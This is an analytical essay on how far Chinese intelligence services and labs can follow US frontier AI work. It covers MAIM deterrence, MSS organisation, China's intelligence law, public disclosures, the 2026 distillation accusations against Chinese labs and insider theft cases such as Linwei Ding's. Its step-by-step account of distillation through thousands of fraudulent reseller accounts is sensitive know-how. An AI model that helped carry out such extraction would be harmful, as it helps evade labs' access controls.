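# How well China can track US frontier AI development, and what US security gaps imply

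## The claim that China can follow US AI development

A handful of American companies, known as frontier labs, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of their work happens out of public view. They use and test new models internally before selling access to them, and some models never reach the public. China is the main rival of the United States in AI. Much recent writing on AI and international security relies on an assumption about how much of this hidden work the Chinese government can see, usually that it can see most of what it needs to.

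*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reviews arguments about what China would do if the United States came close to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans in all strategically important fields. One argument is that tracking US AI is in China's strategic interest, that China is a competent actor with advanced espionage and analysis, and that US projects probably will not have security good enough to keep it out. Delaney infers that China's belief about whether American superintelligence would leave it powerless is "closely related (but not identical)" to whether it really would.

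The passage is three sentences long and offers no cases or figures in support. Delaney was collecting the best reasons on each side, and says so, without endorsing all of them. Spelled out, the argument needs five things to hold:

1. Motive. China wants to know how US AI is progressing, and wants it enough to put good people on the task.
2. Ability. Its services have the officers, hackers and technical experts that the task requires.
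3. Access. The labs' defences fail to stop those people from getting at the information.
4. A correct estimate. Analysts turn the fragments into a roughly accurate picture of US progress, early enough for someone to act on it.
5. A correct view of the consequences. Chinese leaders understand what that progress means for China's own position.

Delaney's three sentences mostly cover motive, ability and access, then move quickly to the consequences. However, an intelligence service could obtain a lab's internal documents and misjudge them, or judge them well and fail to persuade anyone in power. Delaney's two counterpoints both concern this later part of the argument. The first is that influential people in China seem more inclined than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models, the text-trained systems at the centre of the labs' work, will lead to superintelligence. If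 they remain doubtful and are wrong, China may be working on other designs when American superintelligence takes it by surprise. The second is that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than using spies to follow its development. Delaney still assigns a probability of about 70 per cent to the broader premise that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone reaches superintelligence.

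### Why the claim matters

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents the best-known theory that relies on this claim, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, when one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. Espionage is the least severe hostile act the paper lists, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres.

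MAIM requires each side to know more about its rival than nuclear deterrence does. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, which is hard to miss. Sabotage under MAIM has to come before the dangerous AI system exists, so a rival must recognise in time that a research project is getting close. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the theory, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose as one warning line the moment when a large fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation with no human researchers involved. Crossing that line would change how a company organises its research, but its buildings and public products would not have to change on the same day.

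Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could notice anyway. They say security at most labs is "remarkably lax" and leaves the labs' information open to any well-resourced state. They also say intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's technology, since that is their job even when the stakes are low. The second point is firmer, and it makes motive the least controversial part of Delaney's argument. Critics dispute how visible AI projects are, but both sides agree that a state that cannot see them well may strike too early, at a project that posed no threat, or notice too late.

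### What a service would need to know

The technical state of an AI project means what its best models can do, how its staff made them, what they are training next and how fast the project is progressing. These are separate facts, and an intelligence service that learns one may not learn the others.

- Computing power: how many specialised AI chips the project controls, where they are, and whether they can work together on a single training run. This is the most physical of the facts and the slowest to change.
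- Capabilities of unreleased models: what the lab's best internal system can do today. Published products give only a lower limit.
- Methods: the data, training techniques and engineering behind those capabilities.
- Training plans: which model comes next, how large it will be and when the lab expects to finish it. Plans live in documents and meetings, and they change often.
- Degree of automated AI research: how much of the work of building the next model AI systems already do themselves. This determines whether progress is about to speed up, and a lab may be unsure of the answer.
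- Leaders' intentions: what executives, and at some point the US government, mean to do with a lead if they get one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives some idea of how hard these facts are to establish. It examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, assuming strong political will on both sides. The checks are locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not running a large training job, and confirming that the results of tests on a model are genuine. Inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres at once. Finding undeclared data centres is harder, and Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips through their narrow supply chain. Working out what the chips are doing from outside signs such as electricity use is likely to be difficult. Even with access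 to the model, inspectors could not settle many important questions about what it can do, because the science of testing is too young.

Spies have no right to inspect facilities, but they need less evidence than treaty inspectors do. Treaty verification has to produce evidence that satisfies a suspicious government and survives deliberate cheating by another. An intelligence service only has to convince its own side, and it could learn more about a training run from one internal planning document than from months of power readings. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowers to be effective across a wide range of questions, which also suggests that inside sources are valuable. Computing power leaves physical traces, but plans, methods and intentions exist in files and in people's heads, so China's ability to obtain them depends on a lab's staff and networks.

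### Tracking a project and copying it

Two kinds of secret come up often in discussions of AI espionage. The first is a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs are good. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training. A frontier model's weights make up a very large file, so a thief has to move a lot of data out of a guarded network.

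The second is an algorithmic insight, a technique or know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. It might be a way of rewarding a model during training, or the discovery that an abandoned approach works at larger scale. Such an insight can be short enough to explain in one conversation, and an engineer who changes employers can take it along without copying any files.

Weights and insights matter most to someone who wants to copy a project by building or running something equivalent. Tracking a project takes much less information. A foreign government could estimate roughly how far a lab had got from a few test results, the size of the current training run and its expected finish date, but these would not help the government's engineers build anything. Copying also takes resources that spies cannot steal. Delaney notes that a shortage of computing power may keep China from competing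 with the United States even if it has the same models.

Stealing a model's weights is not enough to track a lab's progress. The thief can test the stolen model freely, but learns little about any model the lab has begun training since the theft. If the lab later fixes the security flaw, the stolen copy becomes steadily less informative about the lab's current capabilities.

Whether China can copy US AI development or only track it affects what its government would want to do with its knowledge. One reason Delaney gives for why China might refrain from sabotage is that it may expect to follow quickly. If it can keep stealing weights deep into a period of rapid progress, the US never gains a large lead. A government that can watch the lead grow but can't copy the models has much more cause for alarm. MAIM therefore applies most strongly where tracking is easy and copying is hard, and a report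 of stolen AI secrets is little evidence for or against the theory until one knows whether the theft made tracking or copying possible.

### Who would do the collecting

China's main civilian intelligence service is the Ministry of State Security (MSS), founded in 1983. Alex Joske's *State security departments* (2023), which draws on official Chinese histories and biographies, describes the MSS as a national system, though foreign commentary often treats it as a single agency in Beijing. In his account, provincial agencies carry out most of the foreign intelligence operations and together have perhaps ten times the central ministry's staff. The Jiangsu department, for example, tried to steal aviation technology from American and French companies. When Joske wrote, nobody had publicly attributed a cyberattack to the central ministry, but governments and security analysts had traced intrusions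 to state security organs in Sichuan, Guangdong, Hainan, Shandong and Tianjin.

The size of this system is a poor measure of how much of it targets the United States. Peter Mattis told a commission of the US Congress in 2016 (*Chinese Human Intelligence Operations against the United States*) that only a few provincial departments routinely collected intelligence on American targets, while the others took opportunities that passed through their territory.

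Beijing has tightened its control over the provincial bureaus, though. Edward Schwarck reconstructs the change from scattered official sources in *The Power Vertical* (2024). For the system's first seventeen years, local Communist Party committees appointed the bureau chiefs, paid the salaries and could block operations. One city bureau in Guangxi spent an average of 40.4 million renminbi a year on administration between 1997 and 2004 and 1.43 million on operations, and the ministry contributed only to operations. A reform in 2000 put city bureaus under their provincial bureaus, and another in 2016–17 gave the ministry control of the provincial bureaus' personnel, budgets and oversight. If Beijing now decides that American AI labs are a priority, it can order several bureaus to work on them together. Schwarck's sources from the 1990s describe such coordination as very difficult. He says direct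 evidence on the latest reform is sparse, and he infers much of its effect from the effects of the earlier one.

The ministry also very likely provides technology for the provinces' human and cyber operations, according to *BIETA* (Thorne, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future. As evidence, Thorne points to a Beijing electronics institute, identified in the report as almost certainly affiliated with the ministry, that works on steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking files.

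The armed forces have their own collectors. Mattis names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department as the military's main service for human intelligence, information obtained through people. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a survey of Chinese economic espionage by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes the case of Unit 61398, a military cyber unit. In 2014 the United States indicted five of the unit's officers over the theft of business secrets from companies including Westinghouse and SolarWorld. The survey uses department names from before the army's reorganisation began in late 2015, so its chart of who reports to whom is out of date even where its cases are sound.

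These services also use outsiders. In July 2025, Italy arrested Xu Zewei at the request of the US. According to ITIF, Xu had worked for Shanghai Powerock while the Shanghai State Security Bureau directed his hacking. In an earlier case against the Hainan department, US prosecutors said staff at Chinese universities had helped it find hackers and linguists who could interpret the stolen material. A service needs people who can read the foreign technical files it steals, and it would also need AI engineers to understand a frontier lab's internal notes.

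According to Mattis, the largest part of China's effort to acquire foreign science and technology happens outside the intelligence services, though spy cases tend to obscure this. A specialised bureaucracy catalogues and distributes technical information, and most of its work has little to do with secrets. Mattis also rates open-source collection, including conversations between foreign visitors and analysts at MSS think tanks, as perhaps the strongest part of China's human intelligence.

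### The duty to assist

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep its secrets. Article 10 lets the intelligence agencies operate at home and abroad. Under Article 12 they may form cooperative relationships with individuals and organisations and entrust them with tasks, and under Article 14 they may require help. Anyone who obstructs the agencies risks up to fifteen days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution.

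How much the 2017 National Intelligence Law changed is open to argument. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, saw a shift in citizens' obligations from defence to offence, and noted that the law does not distinguish obstruction from a mere failure to help. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the law as codifying existing practice while adding significant new principles. These readings are compatible because the intelligence services could already pressure people before 2017, and the law made refusal riskier.

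The law could plausibly help China follow American AI in two ways. First, Chinese nationals working for American firms in China may be compelled to assist intelligence work, as the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned businesses (NCSC, 2023). Second, and less often discussed, Articles 12 and 14 would let a state security bureau call on engineers at China's own AI companies to interpret what it had collected. Those engineers are probably the people in China best able to judge American methods. The text of the law shows that the services have this power, but not how often they use it or how willingly people comply.

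### Known weaknesses

Competence in this system is uneven. In 2016, Mattis found no sign of central training for new MSS officers. Each province recruited its own from local universities, which varied widely in quality, and the purges of the Cultural Revolution had destroyed much of the older generation's skill in handling foreign agents. China's services also preferred to recruit and meet sources inside China. This favoured sources who travel there for work, such as China specialists, and left gaps in coverage elsewhere. An engineer at a California lab may have no professional reason to go. Mattis already saw the services becoming more aggressive abroad, so his 2016 assessment probably understates what they can do now.

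Corruption is better documented for the past than for the present. Schwarck quotes Chinese security officials of the late 1990s complaining of nepotism, overstaffing and pay so low that it left officers open to recruitment by foreign services. The reform of 2000 removed many of the worst officers. Documents leaked in 2024 show MSS cyber contractors still complaining about pay, and Matthew Brazil, in *China, The Fearful Intelligence Culture*, describes officers caught between a culture that still fosters graft and Xi Jinping's permanent campaign against it. Rivalry between agencies is an equally old problem. *Beyond Spy vs Spy*, a 2012 essay in the CIA's journal, described civilian ministries with competing lines of authority and said only the military could combine intelligence from every kind of source. The centralisation of 2016–17 should since have eased some of these problems on the civilian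 side.

The tendency to report what superiors want to hear could do more damage, because better hacking would not fix it. Schwarck cites a city bureau chief in Jiangxi who wrote in 1999 that local party committees routinely suppressed bad news, enough to affect what the central government could know. That evidence comes from inside the system, but it concerns news that embarrassed local officials. A report on an American lab would be awkward only if it contradicted the leadership's own view of AI. Former US officials interviewed in Ingber (2022), *Former US Officials Offer a Look Inside the PRC Intelligence Community*, said that Chinese intelligence often conforms to political framing in this way, and that officers may attribute an unwelcome message to a foreign expert. If so, unwelcome facts can still reach the leadership.

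Research on China's past crises suggests that the structure at the top matters as well. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost, 2023) argues that leaders misjudge less when their institutions carry information up to them and make agencies compete openly over it, while fragmented or siloed institutions raise the risk of error. Jost's 2024 book, *Bureaucracies at War*, explains that leaders choose the worse arrangement anyway because the institutions that inform them best also give the bureaucracy power to punish them. The theory concerns decisions about war and has not yet been tested on a case about AI. Outsiders also know very little about how the Chinese services digest the terabytes they collect, or in what form the results reach decision-makers, as The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, concedes.

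## What China can learn from public sources and from using US models

Frontier labs publish a good deal about their work, partly to attract customers and recruits and partly because regulators require it. People in most countries can also buy access to the models. Each kind of source covers a different part of a lab's technical state.

| Public source | What a reader learns | What stays unknown |
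|---|---|---|
| Released models | What the lab's products can do today | What the lab has built since |
| Benchmark results (scores on standard tests) | How released models compare and how fast the best scores rise | How the lab achieved the score |
| System cards and risk reports | Test results, known dangers, sometimes a lab's internal use of a model | Most training data and methods |
| Research papers | Methods, often after a delay | The methods a lab values most |
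| Stock-market filings | Spending on chips and data centres, large contracts | Which training runs the money pays for |
| Satellite images, building permits and power data | Where data centres are, how large they are and when they will open | What the chips are computing |
| Job advertisements and staff moves | Which kinds of research a lab is expanding | Whether the research is working |

System cards, the reports that labs publish about a new model's abilities and dangers, are usually the most detailed of these sources. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to offer to the public. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, an essay from the University of Maryland, recounts that Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced for a broad release. A foreign analyst could learn that without an informant, and could also check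 how seriously to take it. Two months later the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on the model's hacking skills in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), including the sceptics' observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests.

Competitors also learn which ideas work from papers and product launches. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits OpenAI and Google with many of the field's most notable innovations, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Labs with less computing power can keep up partly by replicating such innovations, and they can start before anyone publishes the method. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but didn't publish its training method. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a competitive reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. How much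 of R1 was DeepSeek's own research is still in dispute.

Data centres are harder to conceal than methods. Their cooling equipment and electrical substations are visible from above, and the size of the power connection limits the number of chips inside. If each needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, a one-gigawatt site can run about 500,000 chips. Such figures reveal little about what the chips are doing, as Scher and Thiergart warned.

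Two state laws require the labs to disclose more. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do once a model has them, so a foreign reader can infer which abilities the company expects.

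The more revealing reports go to officials, though. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes what labs should disclose about the models they use internally, covering capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The list is meant for both public system cards and the private periodic reports that regulators receive under SB 53 and RAISE, and the paper weighs the risks and benefits of disclosing each item. On usage, for example, a safety regulator has good reason to ask how much of a lab's research its own models already carry out, but a rival government would like to know too. For now, the rules may not require labs to report much of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points to a blurred line between "deployment", which the rules cover, and "research", which they exempt, so a company may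 be able to use a model heavily in its own operations without reporting it.

### A bureaucracy for reading foreign science

China has a large organisation for exploiting this kind of material. Hannas and Chang (2019), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), trace it to a programme that began shortly after the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. The aim was to "leap past" basic research and join the advanced nations. China sends students abroad and invites foreign experts in. Cooperation societies around the world pass on ideas and put Chinese institutions in touch with talent, and a monitoring system tracks the world's scientific literature around the clock.

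Another CSET study describes the monitoring system in more detail. The system rests on statutes that go back to 1958, and it supported China's development of nuclear weapons. Beijing directs it, but separate, interlocking organisations at every level of government do the work. Its staff include experts in all the relevant disciplines and have more than a dozen professional journals. They spend much effort measuring their own performance and dealing with the "customers" who use their reports.

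CSET puts the workforce at about 100,000 people. *Testimony before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (2022) gives a lower figure of more than 60,000 open-source collectors and analysts. CSET's figure may be higher partly because it includes field operatives. Neither figure measures how many people follow American AI labs, and both come from Americans who were urging Washington to build something similar and so had a reason to stress how formidable the Chinese system is. However, CSET worked from Chinese documents, and its description agrees with Mattis's view that most of China's technology acquisition happens outside the intelligence services.

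In the United States, open-source intelligence mainly supports classified reporting. In China, according to CSET, officials turn to it first, and the Chinese word *qingbao* covers both "information" and "intelligence". China's open-source system is good evidence for the ability step of Delaney's argument, because a government with tens of thousands of people reading foreign science is unlikely to miss a 244-page system card. However, the system developed around fields in which scientists publish their results, and frontier labs leave many of their best methods unpublished.

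### Learning from the models themselves

A Chinese analyst with an ordinary account, perhaps through an intermediary, can establish roughly what a released model can do by asking it a few thousand well-chosen questions. Distillation takes far more questions because its purpose is to train another model on the answers so that it acquires some of the original model's abilities.

Distillation originally meant training a smaller "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model produces. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" 97 per cent and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. The student learns to match that whole list. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 newsletter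 post by the researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that outside customers cannot do this because the labs do not show them the full list. Customers do see the text the model writes, and people now use "distillation" to mean training on that text, which works roughly as follows.

1. Access. Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, so Chinese buyers go through resellers that run large numbers of false accounts. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 at once.
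2. Prompts. Engineers pick an ability they want, such as data analysis, and prepare tens of thousands of tasks that exercise it.
3. Answers. They collect the teacher's responses, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. US labs usually hide that reasoning. Lambert suspects that Google stopped showing Gemini's for fear of distillation.
4. Imitation. The student trains on the collected text by predicting it token by token. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning.
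5. Practice. The student attempts tasks itself, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. This stage, reinforcement learning, has to use the student's own attempts, though a teacher model can help to grade them.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert attributes most of the benefit to the fourth step. That step gives the student model a quick start in a field where its developers are weak. The student can also pick up some of the teacher model's habits, which is why some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude. The lab still has to produce and filter more data afterward and run a long period of reinforcement learning, using its own computing power and engineers.

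Distillation therefore transfers behaviour. The answers do not contain the US model's weights, its training data or the method the US lab used to produce the ability. They also contain nothing about the model the lab will train next, or one it already uses internally. A government tracking US progress would learn little more from sixteen million of a released model's answers than from a few thousand.

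### The accusations of 2026

In a memo sent on 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the US House committee on China that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US labs and had found new ways to disguise them (Taipei Times 2026, from Bloomberg). According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had used third-party services that hid where the requests came from. Google reported similar attempts against Gemini the same month.

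Anthropic followed on 23 February 2026 with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused three Chinese labs of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
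| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use in long tasks |

Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot traffic with the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is the best evidence about tracking in the affair, because it shows a Chinese company watching American releases closely enough to respond within a day. However, MiniMax was responding to a public launch, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company knew about the model beforehand.

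The accusations grew over the following months. In April, a White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly by actors based in China (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Anthropic then told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports that figure and explains why such campaigns are hard to stop. The companies use the same grey market as students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Some resellers also keep their customers' conversations and sell them to Chinese model makers, so a lab can obtain US models' outputs without querying the models itself.

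On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It accuses the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Moonshot alone had drawn on 18 US models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (2026) quotes the advisory as calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

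The agencies also wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies inferred this and presented no direct evidence of state direction, and CyberScoop describes a practice that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not order. The campaigns show that engineers at Chinese companies know the released American models very well, but not whether the Ministry of State Security benefits. The National Intelligence Law would let the ministry ask those engineers for help.

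China rejects the accusations. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, which it had released on 16 July. China's Ministry of Commerce responded in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that the claims lacked any actual evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many US companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry weakened its denial by calling distillation a widely used technique in the same statement. In September the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance and urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that Washington has used the issue to align Congress and the executive branch behind a common agenda.

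### How much distillation explains

The accusers have shown that the practice is large in scale, but its effect on Chinese models is much less certain, and the number of exchanges is a crude measure of that effect. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have mattered to its next major model. But at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thinks could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, had about 20 billion tokens.

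He still doubts that distillation is crucial to what these labs can do, and thinks it is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. Teams that publish their full training recipes have also struggled to get good results using the strongest available models as teachers, and a smaller model often works better. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, losing access to the outputs of American models would probably be a temporary setback for some labs, worst for independent ones and milder for large technology companies with their own data.

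Some of the advisory's details also need careful reading. According to SecureWorld's summary, DeepSeek used outputs from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a campaign that contributed to the training of R1 and V3. Both American models came out in the second half of 2025, months after the first R1, so they can only have contributed to later versions. The agencies also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 because the dates are too close. US export controls had interrupted access to Fable 5 until the end of June, and K3 came out in mid-July. Moonshot could have collected the data but gained little from it.

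Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, offered Congress an indirect argument based on the gap between Chinese models and the American frontier, which has stayed fairly constant at about seven months. Mahmood, who works for the America First Policy Institute, thinks independent research would be very unlikely to produce such a steady gap, while copying naturally would. But Chinese labs could also keep a steady distance without distillation by replicating American ideas from papers and product launches, as Epoch AI describes. Mahmood concedes that the effect of distillation on Chinese progress is hard to estimate.

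Nearly everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports the chip export controls that its findings help to justify. Lambert builds open models, and Olmo 3 relied heavily on training data generated by other models. Distillation probably saves Chinese labs time and computing power on particular skills, especially coding, but the "critical core" claim seems to go further than the published evidence. Either way, Chinese companies have had ample opportunity to learn what the released American models can do.

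### The models nobody outside can use

A lab's unreleased models may be ahead of the ones it sells, and Mythos Preview gives some idea of how far. Anthropic was deciding on internal use of the model in February 2026. It tested the model internally and with a very small outside group, published the system card on 7 April, and then gave access to selected organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported. A successor, Mythos 5, followed in June, and the related Fable 5 was broadly available by early July.

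Foreign observers got official information about the model's abilities up to about two months after Anthropic first considered using it internally, a delay that limits tracking. They could freely query a model of the following generation roughly three months after that, a delay that mainly limits distillation. Anthropic chose to shorten the first delay by publishing a system card for a model it was not putting on general sale.

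Other cases suggest that such delays are normal. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models that companies appear to have used internally before release, and notes that a lab may use a model internally without ever releasing it. Foreign observers could not learn about such a model from a public launch.

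Labs may be most likely to keep internal the models that matter most to Delaney's argument. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected labs to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One predicted that labs would train a large model, hold it back because of its cost and the risk that others would distill it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. These are opinions about the future from a small sample, but if this prediction is right, China will be able to learn less and less about a lab's best model from the products it sells, partly because of Chinese distillation.

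Countermeasures against distillation could also mislead Chinese engineers about how capable the released models are. In their September advisory, the US agencies recommended that labs quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, for example by reducing the depth of reasoning. Engineers who test a model through such an account would underestimate it. They could compare the results with published benchmarks and with answers from other accounts, so they would probably discover the deception soon if the model were on general sale. They would have much less to compare if the model were restricted.

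Even a restricted release exposes a model to people outside the lab. Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, gave a group of technology partners access to the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Employees of those companies could see what the model could do, months before any Chinese lab could buy access to its successor.

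## Employees, recruits and informants

A lab's employees know the most about its unreleased models. They use the models, read the test results and attend the meetings where managers plan the next ones. A foreign intelligence service with a source among them can learn about a model before its public release.

These people's knowledge also takes up very little space. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, estimated that around 1,000 employees of a leading US lab had fairly broad access to its algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. Dean counts a leak as serious if it includes at least one of the ten most valuable kilobytes of information from the past month, and a kilobyte holds less than 200 words of plain text. Dean puts the weights of a frontier model at about two terabytes, roughly two billion times the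 size of that kilobyte.

Tracking a project can take as little as one sentence from a source, such as a report that a new model has finished training and now does most of the lab's coding. How many employees could provide such a report depends on its subject. Anyone who uses an internal model at work can judge what it does, but perhaps only a few teams know the training method, and only executives and board members may know what the company would do with a large lead.

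### Kinds of source

A recruited employee knowingly works for a foreign government. This has happened at Twitter, a large American technology company, though for Saudi Arabia rather than China. Employees Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Prosecutors charged both men and a third, Ahmed Almutairi, as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia, according to the department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022.

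US prosecutors allege that China's MSS also runs agents inside the United States. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges Two Individuals With Acting As Agents Of The PRC* describes the arrest of two Chinese nationals, Yuance Chen and Liren Lai, as disrupting a clandestine MSS network. The case did not involve an AI lab, but it suggests that the ministry no longer relies only on meeting sources inside China, the practice Mattis described in 2016.

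A government can pressure employees to cooperate by threatening to harm them, their businesses or their relatives. China's National Intelligence Law makes it easier to pressure people with ties in China, whatever their loyalties. Other people may use false identities to get jobs at a company and collect information. Anthropic raised both risks in the filing it made before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It said it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", and that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they joined (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

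Companies describe risks broadly in such filings because investors may sue over an undisclosed risk. But in the statement about applicants, Anthropic describes something it says has happened. In the quoted passage, it does not name a country or say whether any of these applicants were hired or had a motive beyond earning a salary.

Many employees leave for a rival, which is legal, but taking confidential material with them is theft. Chinese recruitment schemes have sometimes encouraged such theft. ITIF gives the example of Yu Long, who worked at the research centre of the American manufacturer United Technologies and applied to China's Thousand Talents Program, which was set up in 2008 to attract scientists. The programme asked Long for documents to support the claims in the application, and the employer's files could serve as that proof. American authorities arrested Long in November 2014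 over an attempt to fly to China with papers on the engines of the F-22 and F-35 fighters, and Long later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to steal trade secrets.

China removed the Thousand Talents programme's membership list from the internet once American investigators took an interest. A successor scheme's targets include senior technical staff at internationally known companies. ITIF cites a 2019 New York Times report that 600 Thousand Talents recruits worked for US companies. That figure counts members of a recruitment scheme, and most of what such schemes do is legal.

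Finally, some people talk too freely to a former colleague, at a conference or over dinner. They may never learn that the listener reported the conversation. Such talk leaves prosecutors little evidence, so court records are a poor guide to how much an intelligence service learns this way.

### Linwei Ding at Google

In January 2026 Linwei Ding became the first person convicted in the United States on economic espionage charges related to AI. Ding, a Chinese national, had joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to trial evidence described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and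 by early 2023 he was founding another. He pitched investors on an AI supercomputer adapted from Google's designs. He moved the files to a personal machine in December 2023 and resigned from Google within two weeks.

The documents described Google's infrastructure for training and running large models: its own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would help someone build a similar data centre, but that person would learn much less from them about which model Google was training or how good it was. So Ding's theft is better evidence that insiders can help China copy American AI than that they can help it track American progress.

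The jury took three hours to find Ding guilty on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which carries a longer maximum sentence. The espionage charges differed only in requiring that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

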